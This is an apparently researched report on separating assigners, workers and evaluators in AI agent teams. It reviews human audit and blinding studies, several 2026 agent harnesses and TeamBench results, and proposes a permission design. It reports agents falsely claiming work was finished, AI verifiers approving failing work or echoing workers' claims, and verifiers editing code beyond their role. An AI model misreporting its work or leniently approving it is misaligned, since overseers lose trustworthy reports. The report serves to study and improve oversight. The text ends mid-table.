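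Under the new scheme, auditors reported higher pollution from the beginning, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise its timing and the estimate depends on how they model the trend.

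Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new scheme, so the scheme did not merely attract more honest firms.

### Assessors who do not know the treatment

In a randomised clinical trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives, and an assessor later judges the outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. The assessor is "blinded" if they do not know which treatment the patient had. Trials test a weaker form of separation, in which the evaluator is kept from knowing the assignment. They do not test whether an assigner judges badly, since no person makes the assignment.

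*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) used odds ratios to compare blinded and unblinded assessors' judgements of the same outcome in 21 trials with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Suppose a blinded assessor counts 50 unhealed wounds among 100 patients on the standard treatment and 40 among 100 on the new one. The odds of failure are 50/50 = 1 and 40/60 = 0.67, so the odds ratio is 0.67 and the new treatment appears to help. An unblinded assessor of the same patients counts 50 and 30. The odds ratio is now 30/70 = 0.43, so the treatment appears to help more. Dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.43/0.67 = 0.64.

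The patient counts are invented, but 0.64 is the average that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A value of 1 would mean that blinding made no difference. Unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups, recording 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients on the experimental treatment and 18% fewer in the control group.

In the typical trial, changing the verdict on 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors disagreed on many more patients, about 22% in the typical trial with data, but most of the disagreements cancelled out. An overall agreement rate can therefore hide a bias. A developer who compares an AI evaluator with human reviewers should count the work it wrongly accepts separately from the work it wrongly rejects.

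The theory of self-review predicts that assessors with more invested in a trial will be more biased. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial as a whole, as a rough measure of how much they wanted the treatment to work. They found no significant association between this score and the size of the bias. Twenty-one trials are too few to rule one out, so it remains unclear whether a personal stake or merely an expectation distorted the assessors' verdicts.

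A much larger study, known as MetaBLIND, points the other way. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) gathered 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. (A meta-analysis pools several trials of the same question.) Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials with and without blinding. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the comparison covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. The average ratio of estimated treatment effects was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% credible interval from 0.86 to 1.18. More subjective outcomes showed no clear sign of greater bias. Moustgaard and colleagues write that they had not expected the result.

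Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two verdicts on largely the same patients, so differences between patients, hospitals or treatments can explain little of the gap. Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which may differ in much more than blinding. For instance, trials that admit a broad range of patients and do little to make them follow the treatment may be less likely to use blinding, and may also find smaller benefits. That would offset the optimism of unblinded assessors and bring the average close to 1.

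Confounding of this sort is a possible explanation, but nobody has shown it is the right one. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that trials without blinding tend to have other weaknesses, and that these would normally exaggerate the apparent effect of not blinding. When they adjusted for several such weaknesses, one at a time, the result hardly changed. They also list ways their method could miss a real bias. Trial reports often describe blinding poorly, so some trials may be in the wrong group. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when the results already look alike.

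Comparisons within trials also have weaknesses. Few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual. The two assessors also sometimes worked differently, as in one trial of a treatment for facial folds, where clinicians inspected patients in person while the blinded evaluators looked at photographs. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked for five problems of this kind and found at least one in every trial, though the problems did not clearly affect the results.

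Other reviews show the same split. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled four studies that compared different trials and also got an average of 1.01. For subjective outcomes, it reported exaggerated effects from three studies, including the 2012 study of 21 trials. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials, though even its between-trial comparisons lean towards exaggeration. In cancer research, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* reports that studies comparing local investigators' verdicts with those of central reviewers have given inconsistent results.

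The comparisons within trials are better evidence on whether knowing the treatment can change a verdict, and they indicate that it can. They are weaker evidence on how often it does. The 2012 and 2020 intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so both are roughly compatible with a modest average exaggeration. But an average would be a poor guide to any particular trial, since the ratios in the 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that unblinded assessment causes considerable bias in some settings, say it is unclear which, and recommend that trials keep blinding where they can.

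### From people to AI agents

The Gujarat result depends heavily on auditors' careers and fees. Random assignment would stop an orchestrator from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, as it stopped the plants. But the audit firms that worked under both systems also behaved differently under each, and that part of the effect is the least likely to carry over to an AI evaluator that gains nothing from being chosen again.

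Backchecks would measure how often an AI evaluator is wrong, even if they do not deter it from giving false verdicts. They are also easy to run, because a second agent can test the same code without travelling to a plant.

Loyalty may matter less among agents than among human supervisors, who can spend years beside the people they hired. But the business students in the 1982 study were biased even though they had never met the employee they promoted and had no job to lose if the promotion looked foolish. Escalation of commitment therefore seems more likely to appear in AI agents than the behaviour of the Gujarat auditors. The students were still people, though, and could feel awkward about a bad choice, so only tests on agents can settle whether agents share the bias.

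Such tests avoid much of the difficulty that makes the medical studies disagree. A doctor who has learned which treatment a patient received cannot forget it, so researchers need a second assessor, who may differ in other ways. A developer can test the same model with and without a record that it assigned the task, and repeat the comparison on thousands of pieces of work. Blinding is also easier because the harness can leave out who did the work. The work itself may still reveal this, much as an X-ray can show an implant to a blinded assessor.

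Copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults, a problem that human auditors mostly do not share. The Gujarat scheme drew on dozens of separate audit firms, so a plant that got a careless auditor one year could get a careful one the next. Picking an evaluator at random from twenty copies of one model gives much less variety.

Developers could adapt an experiment from *Bias in Performance Ratings* (2008), in which 210 participants chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a later session they rated the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected, or a third person whose application they had never seen. The third person provides a baseline for distinguishing between favouring the chosen candidate and penalising the rejected one. In the software team, the orchestrator would choose between agents A and B for a task and then judge identical code under the name of A, B or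 an unfamiliar agent C. If the orchestrator accepted more faulty code under the chosen agent's name than under C's, it would be favouring its own choice. If it rejected more sound code under the rejected agent's name than under C's, it would be behaving like Schoorman's overruled supervisors.

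## How do systems of AI agents divide assigning, doing and judging?

Since the start of 2026, several developers have described in detail how their agent teams work. Most of them mainly wanted to keep agents on course through a long project, and none set out to test separation of duties. But every developer has to choose who assigns a task, who judges the result and who decides what happens next. Most of the evidence on how well the designs work comes from the developers themselves.

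### One orchestrator assigns and accepts

The simplest arrangement is the "hierarchical process" in CrewAI, a software framework for building agent teams. The developer either supplies a manager agent or names a language model for the framework to create one from. According to CrewAI, tasks start unassigned. The manager gives each task to an agent based on that agent's capabilities, reviews the output and assesses whether the task is complete.

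This arrangement satisfies maker–checker, but one agent both assigns and judges, like the orchestrator that overlooked the customers who pay in euros.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a similar experimental feature. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how a lead session assigns tasks to other sessions and combines their results. Osmani explains in *Claude Code Swarms* that, for risky work, the user can require one of those sessions to write a plan and get the lead's approval before changing any files. If the lead also judges the finished code, its verdict reflects on its own decisions to assign the task and approve the plan.

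### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness that builds a web application from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a product specification. A generator writes the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator then opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also checks the database and the server's responses.

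Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Because the evaluator was also a language model, it still tended to judge another model's output generously. But Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own code.

The planner deliberately leaves technical detail out of the specification, because a technical mistake would spread to everything built on it. This makes the specification too vague to test against, so before each sprint the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract", and the generator writes no code before then. One contract, for the level editor of a video game maker, had 27 criteria. The evaluator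 also scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of what went wrong.

The planner, which is the main assigner, has no say in these contracts, so the evaluator has a chance to notice what the planner left out, such as the customers who pay in euros. But agreeing to a contract also gives the evaluator a decision of its own to defend. If the contract ignores euros, the evaluator will probably test the code without them.

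At first, the evaluator found real faults but argued that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The developer read its logs for verdicts he or she disagreed with, then rewrote its instructions to correct them. After several rounds the evaluator graded reasonably, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. This procedure brings an evaluator's verdicts closer to one person's judgement, so it depends on that person looking at enough of the work.

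Anthropic asked both the harness and a single agent for a program for making retro video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a working game, with some rough physics and a wall too high to jump over. However, the planner had expanded the prompt into 16 features over ten sprints, so the extra money also bought a larger program. This single comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

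Anthropic later moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and removed parts of the harness one at a time to see which still mattered. It dropped the sprints because the newer model could work coherently for over two hours without them, and it moved the evaluator to the end of the run. It kept the planner because the generator built a less ambitious application without it. The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

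Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Dropping the sprints may also have changed who set the criteria. The contracts were part of the sprints, and in the music run the evaluator cited the planner's specification to justify its objections. If the specification became the main standard, the simpler harness gave the assigner more influence over the verdict than the original did.

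### Cursor's planners, workers and judge

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run hundreds of agents at once on a single project, such as a web browser built from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes how the company organised them. At first, the agents had equal status and chose their own tasks from a shared file. They made small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

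Cursor therefore divided the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers pick up the tasks, finish them and add their changes to the shared code. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

This judge evaluates only the project as a whole. In the software team, agent A's code would go into the product as soon as A considered it finished, and the judge would later decide whether the invoice feature needed another round of work. The judge could easily miss a currency error if the feature seemed complete overall.

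Cursor then removed the judge, as Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The version with a judge also had a planner and an "executor", a lead agent responsible for carrying out the plan. Lin says this design was too rigid, because each cycle lasted as long as its slowest worker and nobody could change the plan partway through. Cursor gave the planning to the executor and dropped the judge, since the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

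The executor then started to claim that work was finished when it wasn't. It also paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and refused to create more than a few tasks. Lin blames the number of jobs it had at once, including planning, reviewing code, merging changes and judging whether the work was done. One would expect premature claims when the agent that assigns work also takes over judging it. But Cursor had changed several things at once, and an overloaded agent might make the same claims without being biased towards its own assignments.

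Cursor's solution was to separate planning from coding again, without restoring the judge. When a worker finishes its task, it writes a report that includes any doubts and departures from the instructions. The system sends this report to the planner that set the task, so the assigner again reads the result and decides what else to do. However, the planner does not know which worker took the task, which removes one possible source of favouritism.

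Cursor also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked quality and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Lin found that requiring every change to be fully correct slowed the system badly, because agents rushed to fix the same small error and got in each other's way. Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate instead, and Lin recommends a clean-up pass before release. The queue is an argument against a single evaluator for everything, but a weaker one against giving each task its own evaluator, since these can work at the same time.

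By the time of Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, later in 2026, Cursor had added reviewers to the system. Cursor tried giving them the worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the code, and it tried different models. It then tested the new system by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the manual. Lin scored the results with a large set of test queries that the agents did not know about, so neither planners nor workers could tailor their work to the test.

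After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models used, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. Lin suspects the reviewers contributed a lot to the quality. But Cursor had also changed how planners share decisions and how agents resolve conflicting edits, so the scores don't isolate the effect of review.

### Assignment by fixed code

Bernstein, another system for coordinating agents, allocates tasks without using language models. According to Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a record of a design decision from March, ordinary Python code determines which task runs next, which agent gets it and when to retry or give up. A model may break the user's goal into tasks, or the user can write the plan.

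Once an agent finishes, fixed checks test whether, for example, a file exists and the tests pass. The user can also switch on a quality review, off by default, in which a model judges the work and returns "pass", "revise" or "fail". For high-stakes changes, such as security code, there is also an optional independent review by a different model.

The project has practical reasons for assigning tasks with fixed code. In an earlier system, a manager agent called PAPA regularly stopped responding, which left the other agents without work. Its context also grew with every agent and task, so coordination became expensive. When a model makes a bad assignment, developers often can't reproduce the decision to find out why. Fixed code avoids these problems, but it can't revise a plan that turns out to be wrong, and someone has to clarify vague tasks before they enter the queue.

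Fixed code removes some possible causes of biased verdicts, although bias is not among these reasons. A scheduler that matches tasks to agents by rule earns no reward for a finished task and has no earlier statement to stay consistent with. Whoever wrote the plan can still leave out the euros. If agent A also writes the tests that its code must pass, and the user has left both reviews off, A largely judges its own work.

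### The designs compared

The table lists Cursor twice, because removing the judge changed the answers in three columns.

| Design | Who assigns | Who sets the criteria | Who judges | Who chooses the evaluator | Who acts on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI's hierarchical process | Manager agent | Manager agent, within the developer's instructions | Manager agent | The developer, by choosing the manager | Manager agent |
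| Anthropic's harness with sprints | Planner sets the features; generator takes them one at a time | Generator and evaluator, by agreement | Evaluator | The developer | Harness fails the sprint; generator makes the repairs |
| Cursor with a judge | Planners create tasks; workers pick them up | Planners | Judge, once per cycle | The developer | Harness starts another cycle or stops |
| Cursor without a judge | Planners create tasks; workers pick them up | Planners | The planner that set the task | Nobody; the report returns to that planner automatically | The same planner |
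| Bernstein | Fixed code, from a plan by the user or a model | Whoever writes the plan | Fixed checks, plus optional model reviewers | The user, in the settings | Fixed code |

In these designs, the developer or user chooses the evaluator before the run, so the agents can't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one the way the plants in Gujarat could. The assigner has more influence over the criteria for judging the work. In both Cursor designs, the planners decide what each worker must achieve, and in Bernstein the same model may write the tasks and their criteria.

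### Products with a separate grader

Some 2026 products run the evaluator in a separate context as a standard feature. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes one in which the user writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. The harness then automatically starts a grader with its own context, so that the main agent's choices don't influence it. If the grader finds the work unsatisfactory, the harness returns the grader's comments and the agent tries again, up to three times by default and 20 at most. The user sets both the task and the criteria, but neither the user nor the agent picks the grader.

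The grader uses the same model and tools as the agent it judges. It sees the rubric and the work but not the agent's reasoning. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, warn that a grader approves everything by default, and that a vague rubric lets it do so without checking. They tried the product on a research brief about electric-car charging stations. The task asked only for figures from a named company, but the rubric required the company's official annual or quarterly report as the source. The grader rejected the brief twice, the second time because the agent had cited a press release the company filed with the regulator. A grader given only the original task would probably have accepted it.

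Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that, in internal tests, a feature that supplies a detailed rubric and a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The rubric alone might account for some of the gain.

Missions, a product from the company Factory, divides the powers differently. According to *How Missions Work* (Luan, 2026), an orchestrator writes a "validation contract", a checklist of how the finished software should behave, before it divides the project into features. Luan's reason is that a checklist written afterwards would reflect the implementation the orchestrator already had in mind. Each feature is then linked to the checklist items it will fulfil.

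Ordinary code starts the workers one after another and starts fresh validators at each milestone. Some validators read the code and the workers' transcripts, while others use the software as a customer would. The orchestrator can't decide whether validation happens, but it wrote the checklist and decides which of the validators' findings need a repair.

Luan gives figures for one run, which built a copy of the workplace chat program Slack in 16.5 hours. Validation took 37% of that time. None of the six milestones passed at the first attempt, but all had passed by the fourth. The validators raised 81 issues, 65 of them serious enough to block progress, and the orchestrator created 21 repair tasks in response. The validators didn't simply approve the work, but we can't tell from these figures how many faults they missed.

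### GitHub's rule for people who use its coding agent

GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, separates the person who assigns a task to its AI agent from the people who evaluate the result. The agent, called Copilot cloud agent, writes code on request and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the product. Many teams require a certain number of approvals before they accept a change. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval does not count towards that number, so someone else has to approve the change.

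Maker–checker alone would not require this, because the person asked for the code and the agent wrote it, so this is a direct example of keeping the assigner from deciding the outcome. GitHub treats automations, which start the agent on a schedule or when an event occurs, the same way. The person who created the automation can't approve the pull requests it opens.

GitHub says the rule is meant to preserve the usual controls on approvals. If the requester's approval counted, a developer could ask an agent for code, approve it and add it to the product without a second person looking at it. GitHub also lists the requester as a co-author of the agent's changes, so it may be treating that person partly as a worker. The rule has no effect in projects that don't require approvals, and it doesn't specify who picks the other reviewer.

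GitHub has given AI a larger role in reviewing and approving code. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended its full automated review to pull requests that its own coding agent opens. In September it announced that administrators can also let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

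The announcement leaves unclear whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot's own agent wrote the code. GitHub's guidance has required a human to review and merge the agent's pull requests. If a project relied on Copilot's approval alone, the requester's approval still wouldn't count, but the agent and its reviewer would come from the same supplier and might use the same model.

### Building the software team

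The invoice team can combine parts of these designs. Besides the orchestrator, coding agents and evaluators, it needs a criteria writer to turn the company's request into acceptance criteria and an arbiter to settle disputes. Either role can be filled by a person or an agent.

The first step is for the harness to give each agent a separate account with only the permissions its role needs. GitHub's coding agent is a useful model because it can add code to only one branch (a separate working copy) and can't approve or merge its own pull request. The harness also records which agent started which. Otherwise the orchestrator could start a helper under a new name and have it judge the work.

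**Step 2: Fixing the criteria before assigning the work.** The criteria writer lists the criteria from the company's request before the orchestrator divides that request into tasks. One criterion might be that each invoice shows its total in the currency the customer paid in. The harness then locks the list. As in Missions, the orchestrator marks which criteria each task must meet, and the harness rejects a plan that leaves any criterion out. Some criteria need both agents' work, such as that clicking the button downloads the right invoice, so the orchestrator creates a third task to join the two parts.

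**Step 3: Code draws the evaluator.** A script picks an evaluator at random from a pool and records the choice before the coding starts. It excludes the orchestrator, the worker and the criteria writer, which would otherwise judge by standards it wrote. It also excludes any agent that advised on the assignment, because in Schoorman's study, supervisors who had been overruled also shifted their ratings. The pool should contain more than one underlying model if possible.

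**Step 4: The evaluator receives the original request and the work.** It reads the company's request in its original wording, the locked criteria and a fixed version of the code, but not the orchestrator's description of the task or the worker's account of how well it went. It can't edit the code, but it needs a disposable copy of the application, because testing an invoice may mean creating a customer and a payment. If the company has postponed part of the feature, a person should add that to the request so that the evaluator doesn't have to learn it from the orchestrator.

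**In step 5, the harness stores the verdict where neither the assigner nor the worker can edit it.** The evaluator sends the harness its verdict, with evidence for each criterion. The harness checks the names attached to the task and adds the verdict to a log whose entries nobody can alter or delete. If agent A later changes the code, the approval lapses, as on GitHub. A script releases only accepted versions, so the orchestrator can't overrule a rejection.

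**Step 6: A third party settles disputes.** The worker or the orchestrator may object to a rejection only once per version, since otherwise either could keep objecting until an arbiter agreed. Cursor uses a neutral agent to settle conflicting edits, and an arbiter drawn from the pool could settle disagreements about the work in a similar way. The arbiter also sees the orchestrator's task description, because it has to decide whether the code or the assignment is at fault. It can uphold the rejection, overturn it or send the task back for a better description.

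The following permissions enforce these steps. "Submit" means that a party sends an entry to the harness, which then stores it.

| | Criteria writer | Orchestrator | Coding agent | Evaluator | Arbiter | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's request | Read | Read | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Acceptance criteria | Write once | Read | Read | Read | Read | Lock |
| Task descriptions | None | Write | Read its own | None | Read | Read |
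| Code for a task | None | Read | Write its own | Read | Read | Read |
| Choice of evaluator | None | None | None | None | None | Write |
| Verdict log | None | Read | Read its own | Submit | Submit | Add entries |
| Released product | None | Read | Read | Read | Read | Add accepted code |

In outline, the harness would run the following program:

```
criteria = criteria_writer.write(request)
lock(criteria)
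tasks = orchestrator.divide(request, criteria)
refuse the plan if any criterion belongs to no task

for each task in tasks:
    barred = orchestrator, criteria_writer, task.worker, task.advisers
    evaluator = random choice from pool, except barred
    log(task, orchestrator, task.worker, evaluator, chosen_by = harness)

    repeat up to 3 times:
        version = task.worker.submit()
        verdict = evaluator.judge(request, task.criteria, version)
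        log(task, version, verdict)

        if verdict is "reject" and there is an objection:
            arbiter = random choice from pool, except barred and evaluator
            verdict = arbiter.decide(request, task, version, verdict, objection)
            log(task, version, verdict)

        if verdict is "accept":
            release(version)
            go to the next task
        if verdict is "faulty assignment":
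            orchestrator.rewrite_description(task)

    ask a person to decide
```

Suppose the company's request mentions euros, but the orchestrator leaves them out of agent A's task description. The evaluator compares the invoices with the request and rejects the code. Agent A objects that it followed the description. The arbiter reads the description, finds the omission and records the assignment as faulty. The orchestrator then has to correct its instructions before A tries again.

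If the request never mentioned euros either, the criteria writer and the evaluator would have to find out about them another way, such as by looking at a few real payments. The orchestrator can also affect the result by how it divides the work. This arrangement is slower and more expensive than letting the orchestrator judge, because at least one extra agent has to read the request and test the code for every task.

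## Does separating the roles improve what agent teams produce?

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a separate evaluator better than developers' own reports, because they give different arrangements of agents the same tasks and score the results the same way. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, built around the roles of planning, doing and judging.

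### How TeamBench divides the work

In TeamBench, a Planner reads the full requirements and sends instructions to an Executor, which does the work. A Verifier then evaluates the result and accepts or rejects it. The Planner is only partly an assigner, because it decides what work to do but has only one Executor to give it to.

Each agent runs in its own container, a sealed-off environment that holds only the files and tools the agent may use.

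| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Read | None | Read |
| Short brief | Read | Read | None |
| Code and other working files | None | Read and write | Read |
| Messages between agents | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Executor's test logs | None | Read and write | Read |
| Commands, including tests | None | Run | None |
| Verdict | None | None | Write |

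The Executor depends on the Planner for anything that the brief leaves out. The Verifier can compare the work with the full requirements, so it may notice something the Planner didn't pass on, such as the customers who pay in euros. Unlike the evaluator in Anthropic's harness, the Verifier can't run the code, so it has to read the code and rely on the Executor's own test logs.

Kim and colleagues adapted 650 of the benchmark's 851 task templates from bug reports in open-source software and wrote another 161 themselves. In those 161, they put critical requirements only in the full document, so that the Executor would need the Planner's help. When a team finishes, a fixed test script checks the work without using an AI model. The partial score is the share of checks that succeed, and the work passes only if all of them do. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, the script provides an outside measure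 to compare the verdicts with.

Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks under five conditions:

| Condition | Who reads the full requirements? | Who does the work? | Who gives the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | A single agent | The same agent | The same agent |
| Restricted | Nobody | A single agent | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner and Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| No Planner | Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
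| No Verifier | Planner | Executor | Nobody |

The Planner does not give the verdict in any of these, so the experiment can show whether a separate evaluator is better than no evaluator, but not whether it is better than letting the Planner judge.

### Verifiers accepted half of the failing work

To study the verdicts, Kim and colleagues tried every way of filling the three roles with three compact models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the 27 teams attempted each of 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs. The Verifier recorded a valid verdict in 1,083 of them.

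| | Verifier accepted | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Work passed the test script | 285 | 20 |
| Work failed the test script | 384 | 394 |

The Verifiers accepted failing work in 384 of 778 cases, a false-acceptance rate of 49.4%. Gemini-3 Flash accepted 77% of the failing work it judged, Haiku 60% and GPT-5.4 Mini 36%. The Verifiers rejected only 6.6% of the sound work.

The Verifier's rejections were much more informative than its acceptances. Before any verdict, a piece of work had a 28% chance of being sound, which rose to only 43% if the Verifier accepted it and fell to 5% if the Verifier rejected it.

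The other 942 runs ended without a valid verdict because of time-outs, harness errors or unfinished turns. Counting all of them as failing work that the Verifier rejected lowers the false-acceptance rate to 384 out of 1,720, or 22.3%. This rate is more relevant to a harness that releases only accepted work, since a missing verdict has the same effect there as a rejection. But it is a poor measure of how well the Verifiers judge, because it includes runs in which they gave no valid verdict.

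Errors in the test script may also explain some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues rank models on 90 tasks but found solutions that pass the script for only 58 of them. A Verifier that accepts work on one of the other 32 may be right. The researchers therefore selected 57 tasks that had a passing solution and met their other checks. On these tasks, the Verifiers still accepted 38.7% of the work that failed the script.

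Kim and colleagues inspected the 384 false acceptances and found three recurring patterns. In an "optimistic" verdict, most common with Haiku, the Verifier approves the work without looking at the Executor's evidence. In an "echo" verdict, most common with Gemini-3 Flash, the Verifier repeats the Executor's claim that the work is complete without checking the work against the requirements. In the third pattern, the Verifier tries to edit the code instead of judging it.

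A Verifier can give an optimistic or echo verdict without any stake in the assignment. These Verifiers had no stake, since they had neither planned the work nor done it, although some ran on the same model as the agents that had, which can also create bias. So having an agent other than the assigner judge the work removes one reason for leniency but can leave many others.

A smaller check suggests that a model's verdict can easily follow one it has already read. Kim and colleagues asked the three models to judge 285 runs. When the models could see the test script's result, they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they couldn't see it, kappa fell to 0.07, and Gemini-3 Flash passed 53% of the runs, compared with the script's 14%. This supports hiding the worker's account of its work from the invoice team's evaluator.

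### What happened without the Verifier

In the main comparison of the five conditions, Gemini-3 Flash filled every role on 155 tasks. Removing the Verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points out of 100. Adding a Planner to a team without one raised it by 2.4 points. The full team scored 0.5 points higher than the single agent on average, which could be due to chance.

A Verifier's objections can lead to changes that make the work worse. One task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The Executor wrote a patch that would have improved the score, but the Verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the Executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. The full team scored 0.25 on this task, and the team without a Verifier scored 0.33.

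On another task, by contrast, the full team scored 1.00 and a single agent with full access scored 0.45. The task involved a project in several programming languages that would not build because each language needed the files in a different place. In the full team, the Planner told the Executor which layout was correct, and the Verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build.

The 5.5-point gain is weak evidence against verifiers in general, because Gemini-3 Flash was the worst of the three models at verifying. In the 90-task ranking of 13 models, without the Verifier, the share of tasks passed fell for seven models, rose for five and stayed the same for one. GPT-5.4's share rose from 27.8% to 34.4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 28.9% to 1.1%.

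Haiku's drop is too large to attribute to the Verifier's judgement without further evidence. As a single agent, Haiku passed 31.1% of the tasks when it could not read the full requirements and only 12.2% when it could. Reading the requirements shouldn't make an agent that much worse, so something else in the set-up may have lowered its results. The cause could be the verdict file, which several models failed to write when working alone. But Kim and colleagues say they counted a run as a pass if the missing file was its only fault, so this may not be the explanation.

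### Where a team helped

The full team and the single agent differed little on average, but the gap varied widely with the single agent's score. Kim and colleagues sorted the 155 tasks into five equal groups by that score. In the group where the single agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher. In the next group the team was 8.8 points ahead, and in the other three it was between 6.8 and 10.1 points behind.

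They explain this by saying that the Planner's guidance helps a struggling agent, while the Verifier's interference hurts one that is already close to a solution. This is plausible, and the two examples fit it fairly well. But some of the pattern would appear even if teams and single agents were equally good. If the single agent has an unlucky run on a task of medium difficulty, the task lands in the lowest group, and an ordinary result from the team looks like a gain. After a lucky run, the same team result looks like a loss.

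Luck affects these scores. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with mixed models, 28.9% of team-task pairings switched between passing and failing. The scores also have a ceiling. In the highest group, the single agent had already scored at least 90, so the team could gain at most 10 points but lose far more. Sorting the tasks by one set of single-agent runs and comparing the team with another set would remove the effect of luck, but not the ceiling.

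### Permissions and instructions

Many agent frameworks separate roles only by instruction, so an evaluator instructed to judge the code can still edit it. Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing teams whose roles existed only in their prompts with teams whose permissions the system enforced.

The prompt-only teams passed 42.7% of 150 runs and the enforced teams passed 40.5% of 148. The difference is not statistically significant, but with samples of this size each pass rate is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

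Behaviour differed much more. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the enforced ones, where they had no permission to do so. Executors did more of their own planning under enforcement (416 events, compared with 261 without it), possibly because an Executor that can't read the full requirements has to fill the gaps in its instructions itself. Overall, agents stepped outside their roles in about 6% of turns in both kinds of team.

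Enforcing separate roles can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise the pass rate. Once a Verifier edits the code, any verdict it gives afterwards is a review of its own work. In the prompt-only teams, a developer who saw only the final verdict couldn't tell whether it came from a separate reviewer or from an agent that had worked on the code.

### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with 18 human participants. One person did everything in 12 sessions, and three people formed a team in 11. In the other 17, one person judged the work of an AI Planner and an AI Executor.

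The people who judged AI agents tended to approve quickly. Half of their sessions lasted three minutes or less, and a typical participant took two recorded actions. They approved the work in 16 of 17 sessions, but only four submissions passed every check when the researchers later ran the test script. The three-person teams took a median of 26 minutes. Their Verifiers approved all 11 submissions, but none passed every check.

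The later run could not fully reproduce one of the tests, so some of these submissions may have been sound. The teams' median partial score was 0.83, which suggests that many were nearly finished. Still, the result does not fit well with Kim and colleagues' main conclusion from the surveys. Team members rated the Verifier's value at 3.75 out of 5, and only 4 of 32 responses named missed verification as a main cause of failure. Kim and colleagues contrast these answers with the AI Verifiers' record, but the human Verifiers seem to have missed faults too, and people who miss a fault are unlikely to report it in a survey.

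Participants also chose their own tasks and whether to work alone or in a team. The sessions therefore can't show whether three people judge better than one, or whether people judge better than AI agents.

### A coordinator that checks the work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same first author as TeamBench, the agent that wrote the plan is also the judge, which is never the case in TeamBench. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each arrangement about the same computing budget.

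In the "independent" teams, agents work separately and nobody compares their outputs before combining them. In the "centralised" teams, an orchestrator divides the task, then checks the agents' outputs before combining them. "Decentralised" teams have no orchestrator, and the agents debate one another's answers. "Hybrid" teams have an orchestrator and also let agents talk to one another.

| Arrangement | Who checks the agents' work? | Error amplification | Average success |
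|---|---|---|---|
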